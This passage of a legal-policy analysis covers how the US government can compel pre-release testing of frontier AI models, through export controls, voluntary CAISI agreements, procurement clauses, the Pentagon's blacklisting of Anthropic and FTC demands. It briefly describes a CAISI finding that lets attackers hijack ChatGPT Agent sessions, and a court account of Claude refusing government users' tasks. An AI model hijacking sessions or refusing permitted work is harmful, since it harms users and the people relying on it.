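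It is unclear how much of this the order produced. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described the promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June, two days before the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The new classifier is the clearest concession, because Anthropic built it in response to the report that prompted the order.

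Nobody has published the standard that Fable had to meet. The four House members asked Lutnick to provide, by 26 June, the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, but no public reply has appeared. The only public account of CAISI's verdict is a one-sentence description by Anthropic, which omits the tests, the scores and any passing mark. Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

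Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale for judging ways to bypass a model's safeguards. One criterion is how much a technique lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. Anthropic says the finding that led to the recall would score low on that criterion. Commerce has not said that it will use the scale. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know which models concern the government.

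For now, Anthropic has to rely on the letter of 30 June. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms of the commitments are not public, and the letter gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal if Commerce decides it has broken them.

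## When does voluntary pre-release testing become compulsory in practice?

The US government tests unreleased models mainly under agreements that developers are free to refuse. Refusing looked riskier after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at officials' request. A court would probably treat such a request as compulsion if officials had threatened to punish a refusal, but a developer would find the threat hard to prove.

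### What CAISI gets by agreement

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, adds that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. This is level 4 access, and nothing public suggests that CAISI receives the weights (level 5).

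By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. In 2024 CAISI and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its launch. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its users. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the model itself could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

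CAISI cannot fine a developer that keeps a model back, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a second voluntary system, led by security agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build it.

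The order required a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST has only an advisory role. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order's wording.

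The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public waits longer. Suppose the imagined developer, six weeks from launch, hands over its model today and the government takes the full 30 days. If the partners then get the model 13 days before the public, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public launch comes on day 43, one day later than planned.

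The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement has limited effect. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence, so officials cannot cite section 3 as their authority for one. But section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the export controls that Commerce used ten days later. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on the disclaimer to sue.

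The order names no statute that would support compulsory review. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system without plausible statutory backing. That is probably true of a published rule, but an unwritten expectation that developers will wait for officials is much harder for a judge to block.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. On 3 August, a White House official had told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

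Public information about the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, but apparently defines neither phrase. The government wants models as close to launch-ready as possible, and keeps them in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access during the review. If that means the developer's own staff, a participating company would lose up to 30 days of using its best model for its own work, a substantial burden for a voluntary arrangement.

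The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October, it withheld all 60 pages of another 30 records.

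According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index to the withheld records lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, before the framework existed. The government also withheld the record it pointed to on the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order from May that includes discussion of the matter with the Justice Department's legal advisers.

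The government withheld the framework partly by citing the exemption for national-security secrets, which protects only classified information. That justification fits poorly with what the official said in August. No court ruling on the withheld records has appeared.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

In late June, as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant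 parts of government had tested and approved it. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic on 12 June.

OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes the restriction to the government's request and objects to making such a process "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that the company presented its compliance as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, and called it "the strongest path to broader availability".

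CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and that night OpenAI announced that it would release the model generally on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase in a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

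So the government obtained further testing (level 4) and a short delay (level 6) without an order. Nobody has reported an explicit threat.

### Is this licensing?

A licensing system needs a standard, an official who decides whether a product meets it, and a penalty for selling without approval. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built such a system piece by piece by setting the standard in secret, choosing who gets a model early, and signalling when the public may have it. The export order against Anthropic serves as the penalty, as an implicit threat to every later developer. Adam Conner, the analysis's author, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that secrecy leaves room for favouritism. For example, an administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave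 out the other's.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", so this criticism doesn't come only from Trump's usual opponents. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the label again in October and asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models by agreement.

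In May 2026, before the order, Ball and Frazier gave reasons for developers to cooperate that do not depend on fear of officials. They argued that no developer wants to read that it skipped federal testing and that cyberattacks followed. They imagined a model with strong hacking abilities being released days before the November elections, and candidates blaming it for the results. A test two or three weeks before launch would protect the developer as well as the public. They also thought that a voluntary system was the developers' best way to avoid a mandatory one. This is a weaker reply to Conner, because a company that cooperates to avoid compulsion is already responding to pressure.

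The history of the agreements supports Ball and Frazier on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing models with the government almost two years before Commerce pulled one off the market, and OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the Anthropic order. The delay is different because OpenAI had planned an open launch, said publicly that it disliked the alternative, and cited the government's request as the reason for the change.

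A little fear would be enough to produce that result. Suppose a developer loses 13 days by complying, and loses none by refusing unless the government responds with an order that keeps the model off the market for 60 days. Refusing then loses more days on average if the chance of such an order exceeds 13/60, or about 22%. The order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, which would raise that threshold to 72%, but on 26 June nobody outside the government knew how long it would last. A partial launch also earns some money, and a recall angers customers who have built products on the model.

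"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though one episode is weak evidence of a permanent system. The arrangement is in one respect harder on developers than a real licence, because an applicant who is refused a licence normally has a written decision to challenge.

### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court considered an officially voluntary system in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered "objectionable" for young readers. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler received at least 35 notices and stopped selling the listed books.

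The state replied that its commission only gave advice, and the commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone. The Court still held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, reasoning that people do not "lightly disregard" officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, was investigating unlawful insurance policies that the gun-rights group offered its members. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to proceed. It held that officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress the group's speech.

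Courts consider four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive, and courts look at the whole context.

A developer would have a mixed case on the public facts of GPT-5.6. The two White House offices made a polite request and have no obvious power to punish a refusal. Lutnick did have such power, had just used it on a competitor, and told OpenAI's chief executive that he wanted the government to approve the model. A judge could reasonably see an implied threat in that conversation. But OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary, and the government's lawyers would emphasize that in their reply. To win, a developer would want emails or testimony showing that officials linked the request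 to export controls or federal contracts.

It would also have to show that officials were punishing or suppressing speech. That was easy to show for books and political advocacy, but it is open to dispute for the release of a model that officials fear because it can break into computers.

A developer could avoid the speech question by arguing that an agency had imposed a requirement without statutory authority. An ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act requires a final agency decision with legal consequences, which a request formally lacks, but courts sometimes consider how the agency acts in practice. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down guidance on monitoring air pollution that the agency called non-binding but treated as binding. A developer that had received the secret framework could try the same argument if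 officials consistently held back models whose makers declined the review, though one delayed launch would hardly establish such a pattern.

### Why developers seldom sue

The delay to GPT-5.6 ended before a court could have done much about it. Courts can hear a dispute that is over if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for review, but a developer would have to spend months arguing for that exception when its model was already on sale. The developer would also need the same officials' goodwill for its next release, and perhaps for a contract or an export licence.

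A developer suing federal officials would have almost no chance of winning damages and could realistically hope only for an order telling them to stop. The NRA sued under a civil-rights statute that covers state officials but not federal ones, and the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow damages claims against federal officials. Even the NRA lost its damages claim against Vullo in 2025, when an appeals court ruled that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

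In both leading cases, the company under pressure complied and somebody else sued. Publishers brought *Bantam Books* after the wholesaler gave in, and the NRA brought *Vullo* after Lloyd's cut its ties. In AI, the plaintiff might be a security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 in June but was not among the approved partners. The firm would have to overcome *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which social-media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts. The Court dismissed the case because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the users could not show that the government had caused their losses or would cause more. Ball and Frazier's reasons for developers to cooperate would help the government make a similar argument about AI. The firm's best evidence would be Altman's announcement, which the Center for American Progress reproduces, that the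 limited launch was "at the request of the US government".

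## What testing can the government require as a customer?

A federal agency can refuse to buy a model until the seller has shown how it performs on almost any relevant test, including one nobody has run yet (level 3). The standard terms now in use require less. Since 19 October 2026, a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, has let agencies run their own tests on AI products they buy. The clause does not cover unreleased models. The Pentagon went much further as a buyer when it blacklisted Anthropic over a contract term, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether that was lawful.

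### The Procurement Act

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president issue policies he considers necessary to carry out the act. Its stated purpose is to give the government an economical and efficient purchasing system, so courts ask whether a president's order has a "reasonably close nexus" to economy and efficiency.

The test grew out of *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had ordered large contractors to follow wage and price guidelines that were voluntary for everyone else. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order because lower inflation among contractors could lower the government's own bills. But it warned that its ruling did not give the president unlimited authority. In *Reich*, the Clinton-era case that Mehra relies on, the same court struck down a ban on hiring contractors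 that permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with federal labour law.

President Biden's September 2021 order requiring federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 was a harder case. It rested on the theory that healthy workers miss fewer days and finish contracts on time. Federal contractors employ roughly a fifth of the American workforce. Three appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, refused to let the government enforce the order against the parties before them. The Fifth Circuit observed that the same theory would let a president make contractors' employees lose weight. The Eleventh read the Act as governing how the government buys things, not as giving it general power over contractors' workplaces. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in April 2023, partly because it thought the major questions doctrine did not apply to presidents.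 Biden withdrew the order the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision as moot. Its view of the doctrine would be harder to defend now that three justices have applied the doctrine to a president's tariffs.

A requirement to test the product being bought easily meets this standard. Without testing, an agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could pay for wrong answers and then pay again to correct them. A test of whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen is harder to connect with the price or quality of an office assistant, although an agency that runs biology laboratories could make that connection. The clause that Bullock and colleagues imagined, which would stop a contractor from publishing any sufficiently advanced model before a safety review, has the weakest connection because it would govern products the government is not buying.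 The courts that rejected the vaccine order would probably reject this clause too.

An agency can decide what it needs and require a test in a single contract without a presidential order. A company that finds the requirement excessive can protest to GAO, which reviews whether it is reasonably necessary to meet the agency's needs. A seller that knowingly submits false test results to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

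### How a term reaches a contract

Most federal contracts take their standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation and agency supplements to it. Amending these regulations normally requires public notice and comment. An agency can act faster by issuing a "class deviation", which changes the clauses for a category of contracts before the formal rule exists.

A testing requirement that passed the nexus test could reach contracting staff in under a month, judging by a recent presidential order on diversity programmes at contractors. That order appeared in the Federal Register on 31 March 2026. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *FAR Class Deviation 2025-09 Amendment 2* (2026), officials had added it to the government's model purchasing text by 20 April, and on 24 April the department told its contracting staff to use that text.

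The White House budget office can also instruct agencies by memo. A memo binds only the agencies, so vendors have no obligation under it until an agency writes the instruction into a contract.

GSA can change existing contracts through a "mass modification" sent to every company on its purchasing schedule. The law firm Bradley (2026) advised contractors that they would have 60 days to accept the first draft of the AI clause and should negotiate any exceptions before accepting. GSA scheduled the final clause for the schedule update of 6 November 2026. If it allows the same 60 days, companies will have until early January 2027 to decide.

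A large developer may be able to negotiate its own terms. Lee and colleagues recount that OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on the day the Pentagon moved against Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement preserved limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic wanted. It relied on technical protections and on placing its own staff alongside the government's. A determined agency could likewise negotiate for red-team reports or early access to a model, and the public might never see the terms.

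### What the budget office wants agencies to ask for

Memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers AI purchases generally and directs agencies to test proposed products where practicable. It also directs them to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance and risk after the purchase. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about someone's benefits, the vendor must help the agency meet separate rules that include testing before deployment. The agency tests the system for its own intended use, so a benefits office would check for wrongly denied claims but would have little reason to check for hacking skills.

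Memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, followed a presidential order against ideological bias in AI. It requires agencies buying a large language model to obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a way for users to report bad outputs, and basic documentation such as a model card, which summarizes how a model was built and how it performed in tests. Agencies can also ask about training methods and evaluation results, particularly for bias. This is level 1 evidence, with some level 2 where the vendor has to write a new document. A developer can meet most of these requirements with material it already publishes.

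Neither memo requires a vendor to hand over its weights or calls for test results from a model the agency is not buying.

Agencies already require one demanding set of tests. Before a cloud service can handle sensitive federal data, it normally needs authorization under a programme called FedRAMP, which requires an outside assessor to test the service's security. Claude received authorization at the programme's highest level in June 2025. The assessor checks things like access controls and encryption, so a model could pass even if it were very good at helping someone attack another company's network. But the programme shows that vendors will pay for new outside tests when a large customer insists.

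### The GSA clause of October 2026

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. The draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful" purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It also called for vendors to disclose how they tested for bias and what limitations they knew about, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

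After industry objections, GSA narrowed the clause in June, but the new draft still came close to requiring tests. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a duty to regularly evaluate the system's outputs against verified factual sources. That duty was part of a set of "unbiased AI principles". The final text mostly drops that term, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and indicates when it is uncertain.

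Four parts of the final clause bear on testing:

- The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this.
- Within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers worse, the contractor must report it, explain how it evaluated the change, and list the harmful effects it found.
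- Before it replaces a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- For AI agents, the contractor must supply a summary of the intermediate steps and sources that the system recorded.

The first is the most useful to an official worried about dangerous capabilities, because "other factors" could include hacking. The government would write the test, so it would not depend on what the developer chose to measure. But *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the right covers the system as deployed and configured for its users. The safeguards therefore stay on during the test, whereas CAISI often gets versions without them under its separate agreements with developers.

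The second item produces a written account of test results, which is level 2 evidence. But the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem, and the weaker guardrails may already be in use by then. The June draft had called for at least 30 days' notice before planned material changes.

The right to try a successor model does not reach level 4, because the 30 days are counted back from the old model's retirement rather than the new model's launch. Suppose the imagined developer releases its new model on 12 July and retires the old one on 31 August. It can give the agency access on 1 August, almost three weeks after the public release, and still provide the full 30 days. The clause protects an agency from having to switch to software it has not tried, but does little to help it check models before release.

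The government can suspend its use of the model at any time, including after a bad test result. The June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. Under either version, suspension affects only federal users, and the developer can keep selling to everyone else.

The government's testing right does not seem to include access to model weights. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft expressly said contractors need not disclose weights, source code or trade secrets. The testing right in the final version calls for tools and interfaces, which a vendor can supply while keeping the weights on its own servers.

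The Defense Department's one prominent AI contract term, Hegseth's "any lawful use" provision, governs what the military may do with a model but does not entitle the department to receive test results.

### Where a buyer's leverage runs out

A company can always decline to sell. Anthropic gave up its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, rather than accept a term it opposed. A testing requirement is usually less objectionable than a demand to permit autonomous weapons, and most developers would accept a reasonable one. But a contract worth up to $100 million a year may not justify a test that might delay a global launch by a month.

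Agencies also often buy AI from someone other than its developer. Defence users, for example, got Claude Gov through partner platforms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft of the GSA clause would have applied to developers who were not parties to the main contract. The final version passes its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this change, writing that obligations should follow the data and "not the model's authorship".

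A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company, which then runs it for an agency on its own servers, may never handle government data, so it could reasonably argue that the clause doesn't bind it. The cloud company is bound, but it did not train the model and may not have the red-team reports. The same problem affects access to a successor model. If an outside developer controls when the old model is retired, the contractor need only pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model once it is available.

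Since 1994 Congress has also told agencies to prefer commercial products and to buy them, as far as practicable, on the terms private customers get. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* found it notable that the March draft left out any reference to vendors' standard terms, which GSA schedule contracts normally include. The final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the same firm's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

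A vendor could object that a pathogen trial or access before launch departs from normal market practice, since few private customers ask for either. The objection is much weaker for tests of a deployed product, because large private customers run those too, and Zava urges them to copy the GSA clause.

The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The majority held that Congress may define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

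A contract can require the vendor to test the purchased model and report the results to the agency without reaching outside the programme. Requiring the vendor to publicly endorse the government's testing policy, or to stop criticizing it, would fall outside the programme. A ban on releasing other models falls somewhere between, depending on how far courts treat releasing a model as speech.

### The blacklisting of Anthropic

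The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not testing, but it led to the only rulings so far on how much pressure the government may put on an AI vendor that rejects a contract term.

In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act and also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier.

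On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that anyone doing business with the military had to cut commercial ties with the company. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* pointed out that, under Hegseth's order, a firm that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not be a defence contractor. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets agency heads exclude suppliers of information technology. Challenges under the second statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

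Anthropic made much the same claims in both courts. It argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public statements, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. It also argued that an American company open about its contract terms was not the kind of risk either statute describes.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit on appeal on 2 April. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in her final judgment of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

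The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three measures had taken effect. Officials first claimed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, then retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which the government attributed partly to Anthropic's hostile tone in the press. The Pentagon also kept negotiating for a contract after the blacklisting, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage.

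Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and held that the company should have had a hearing before the penalties. She also held that the designation fell outside section 3252 and was arbitrary. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin accepted throughout that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, but she objected to the wider punishment.

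### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute. On 25 September, it upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Section 4713 requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" and "deny" their dictionary meanings, neither of which requires a bad motive. The relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to a passage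 quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority thought these events gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. It rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. On procedure, it considered prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards to be enough.

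Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as a defence against deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that the majority's reading would make a contractor a risk for being willing to enforce its own contract. Her reading seems more natural, because the statute's list starts with sabotage. The facts behind the majority's worry also look weaker in Lin's account. One refusal the government kept citing involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

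Both judgments can stand because the courts ruled on different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and the order to cut commercial ties. The Justice Department had already told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude on other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

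### Could refusing a test lead to a blacklisting?

The D.C. Circuit's reading might let the Pentagon require some tests. Suppose it asks to test when a developer's model refuses orders, and the developer says no. Officials could argue that they are now as uncertain about this model as they were about Claude, and that a refusal mid-operation would "deny" them its use. This argument is stronger than it would have been before September. It is weaker for a pathogen test, because too much help with biology would not deny anyone use of the model.

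Officials would still have to explain why declining to buy the model was not enough. They might say that contractors would otherwise build it into systems the Pentagon does buy. A designation would not stop the developer from releasing the model to the public, but it could cost the developer far more than the lost contract. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer facing losses that large might well agree to the test.

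Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October 2026. The request was still pending in mid-November.

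## What can consumer-protection agencies demand, and can they punish inadequate testing?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make a developer hand over its red-team reports and answer written questions about them (levels 1 and 2), even for a model that isn't on sale yet, but it cannot use such demands to order a new test. In October 2026, it sent broad demands for safety records to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC has a much stronger case against a false safety claim than against inadequate testing alone. State attorneys general have similar powers and can often ask for fines, which the FTC mostly cannot do for a first offence.

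### Special reports and civil investigative demands

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to file "special reports" or answer specific questions in writing. The FTC often uses these orders for industry studies.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand only when investigating a possible violation. The U.S. Code (2011) requires it to have "reason to believe" that the recipient has material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient may have to produce documents, hand over objects, write reports, answer questions or testify.

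The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to an organization it does not suspect of breaking the law. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency's current AI investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to the FTC's summary of its powers (2025), the FTC Act defines a corporation as one that operates for its own profit or that of its members. METR therefore probably faces little risk as a defendant. But it may hold test results that developers never published, and the FTC could demand those.

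FTC staff need a commissioner's signature to issue either kind of demand, and the commissioner must act under a resolution the Commission has adopted. In November 2023 the Commission adopted a ten-year resolution covering investigations of AI products, so staff now need only one commissioner's signature for many demands.

A company that objects to a demand first negotiates with the Commission's staff, who often agree to narrow it. If negotiation fails, the company can petition to limit or quash the demand, and the Commission itself decides. The National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* warns that these petitions rarely succeed and usually become public, which reveals an investigation that might otherwise have stayed confidential. But a company that doesn't file one may be unable to raise its objections if the dispute later reaches court.

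To enforce a civil investigative demand, the FTC must ask a federal judge for an order. The judge would apply the lenient *Morton Salt* test, and a company that disobeys the resulting order risks punishment for contempt. A company that defies a 6(b) order also faces a daily penalty, which starts 30 days after a notice of default. In 2025 the penalty was about $700 a day, so a year of refusal would cost roughly $255,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but contempt is a more serious threat.

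A civil investigative demand might even be used to obtain a model's weights (level 5). The statute defines documents to include electronic files and other stored data, which describes a file of weights better than section 705 of the Defense Production Act does. This wording supports a demand for a copy of the weights better than a demand for an account to use the model, because it covers handing over material but does not mention running a service for investigators. The FTC would still have to show that it needed the weights for a consumer-protection case, and the developer could offer a supervised test instead. No public evidence shows that the FTC has ever demanded a frontier model's weights.

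### What the FTC asked in 2023 and 2025

In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand, which *The Washington Post* obtained and published. The agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data and whether ChatGPT had damaged people's reputations with false statements. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a new model. The FTC has not announced a complaint or a settlement. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden to check whether they unduly burdened AI.

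Two months later the FTC began a study of chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. According to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025), the agency sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond and required an official to swear to the answers. It asked how the company had "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" each product before release. For each assessment of possible harm, the company had to list:

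- the problems it found and the thresholds it used to judge them;
- the safeguards it considered, and why it rejected any of them;
- the job titles of the people who approved the release.

The order also required companies to describe how they monitored their products after release and to provide the results of any tests of safeguards they had considered since. It covered products still in development. The imagined developer, with mixed red-team reports and a launch in six weeks, would be uncomfortable answering these questions, especially the one about rejected safeguards.

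The study concerned harm to users, so its questions did not specifically cover pathogens or cyberattacks. But one covered how a company had tested and red-teamed the underlying model. OpenAI's chatbot runs on the same general-purpose models that the company tests for dangerous capabilities, so a complete answer would arguably have included those tests.

The answers were due in autumn 2025, and the FTC does not seem to have published a report on them. Its previous AI study, of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, began in January 2024, and the FTC (2025) published a staff report on it a year later. The agency doesn't have to publish anything, and it can use what it learns to decide whom to investigate.

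### Can a special report require a new test?

The 2025 order required companies to answer with information in their "possession, custody, or control". A company that couldn't answer fully had to provide what it had and explain why the answer was incomplete. As under section 705, a company that had never run a test could say so, though it would be admitting this to the FTC under oath.

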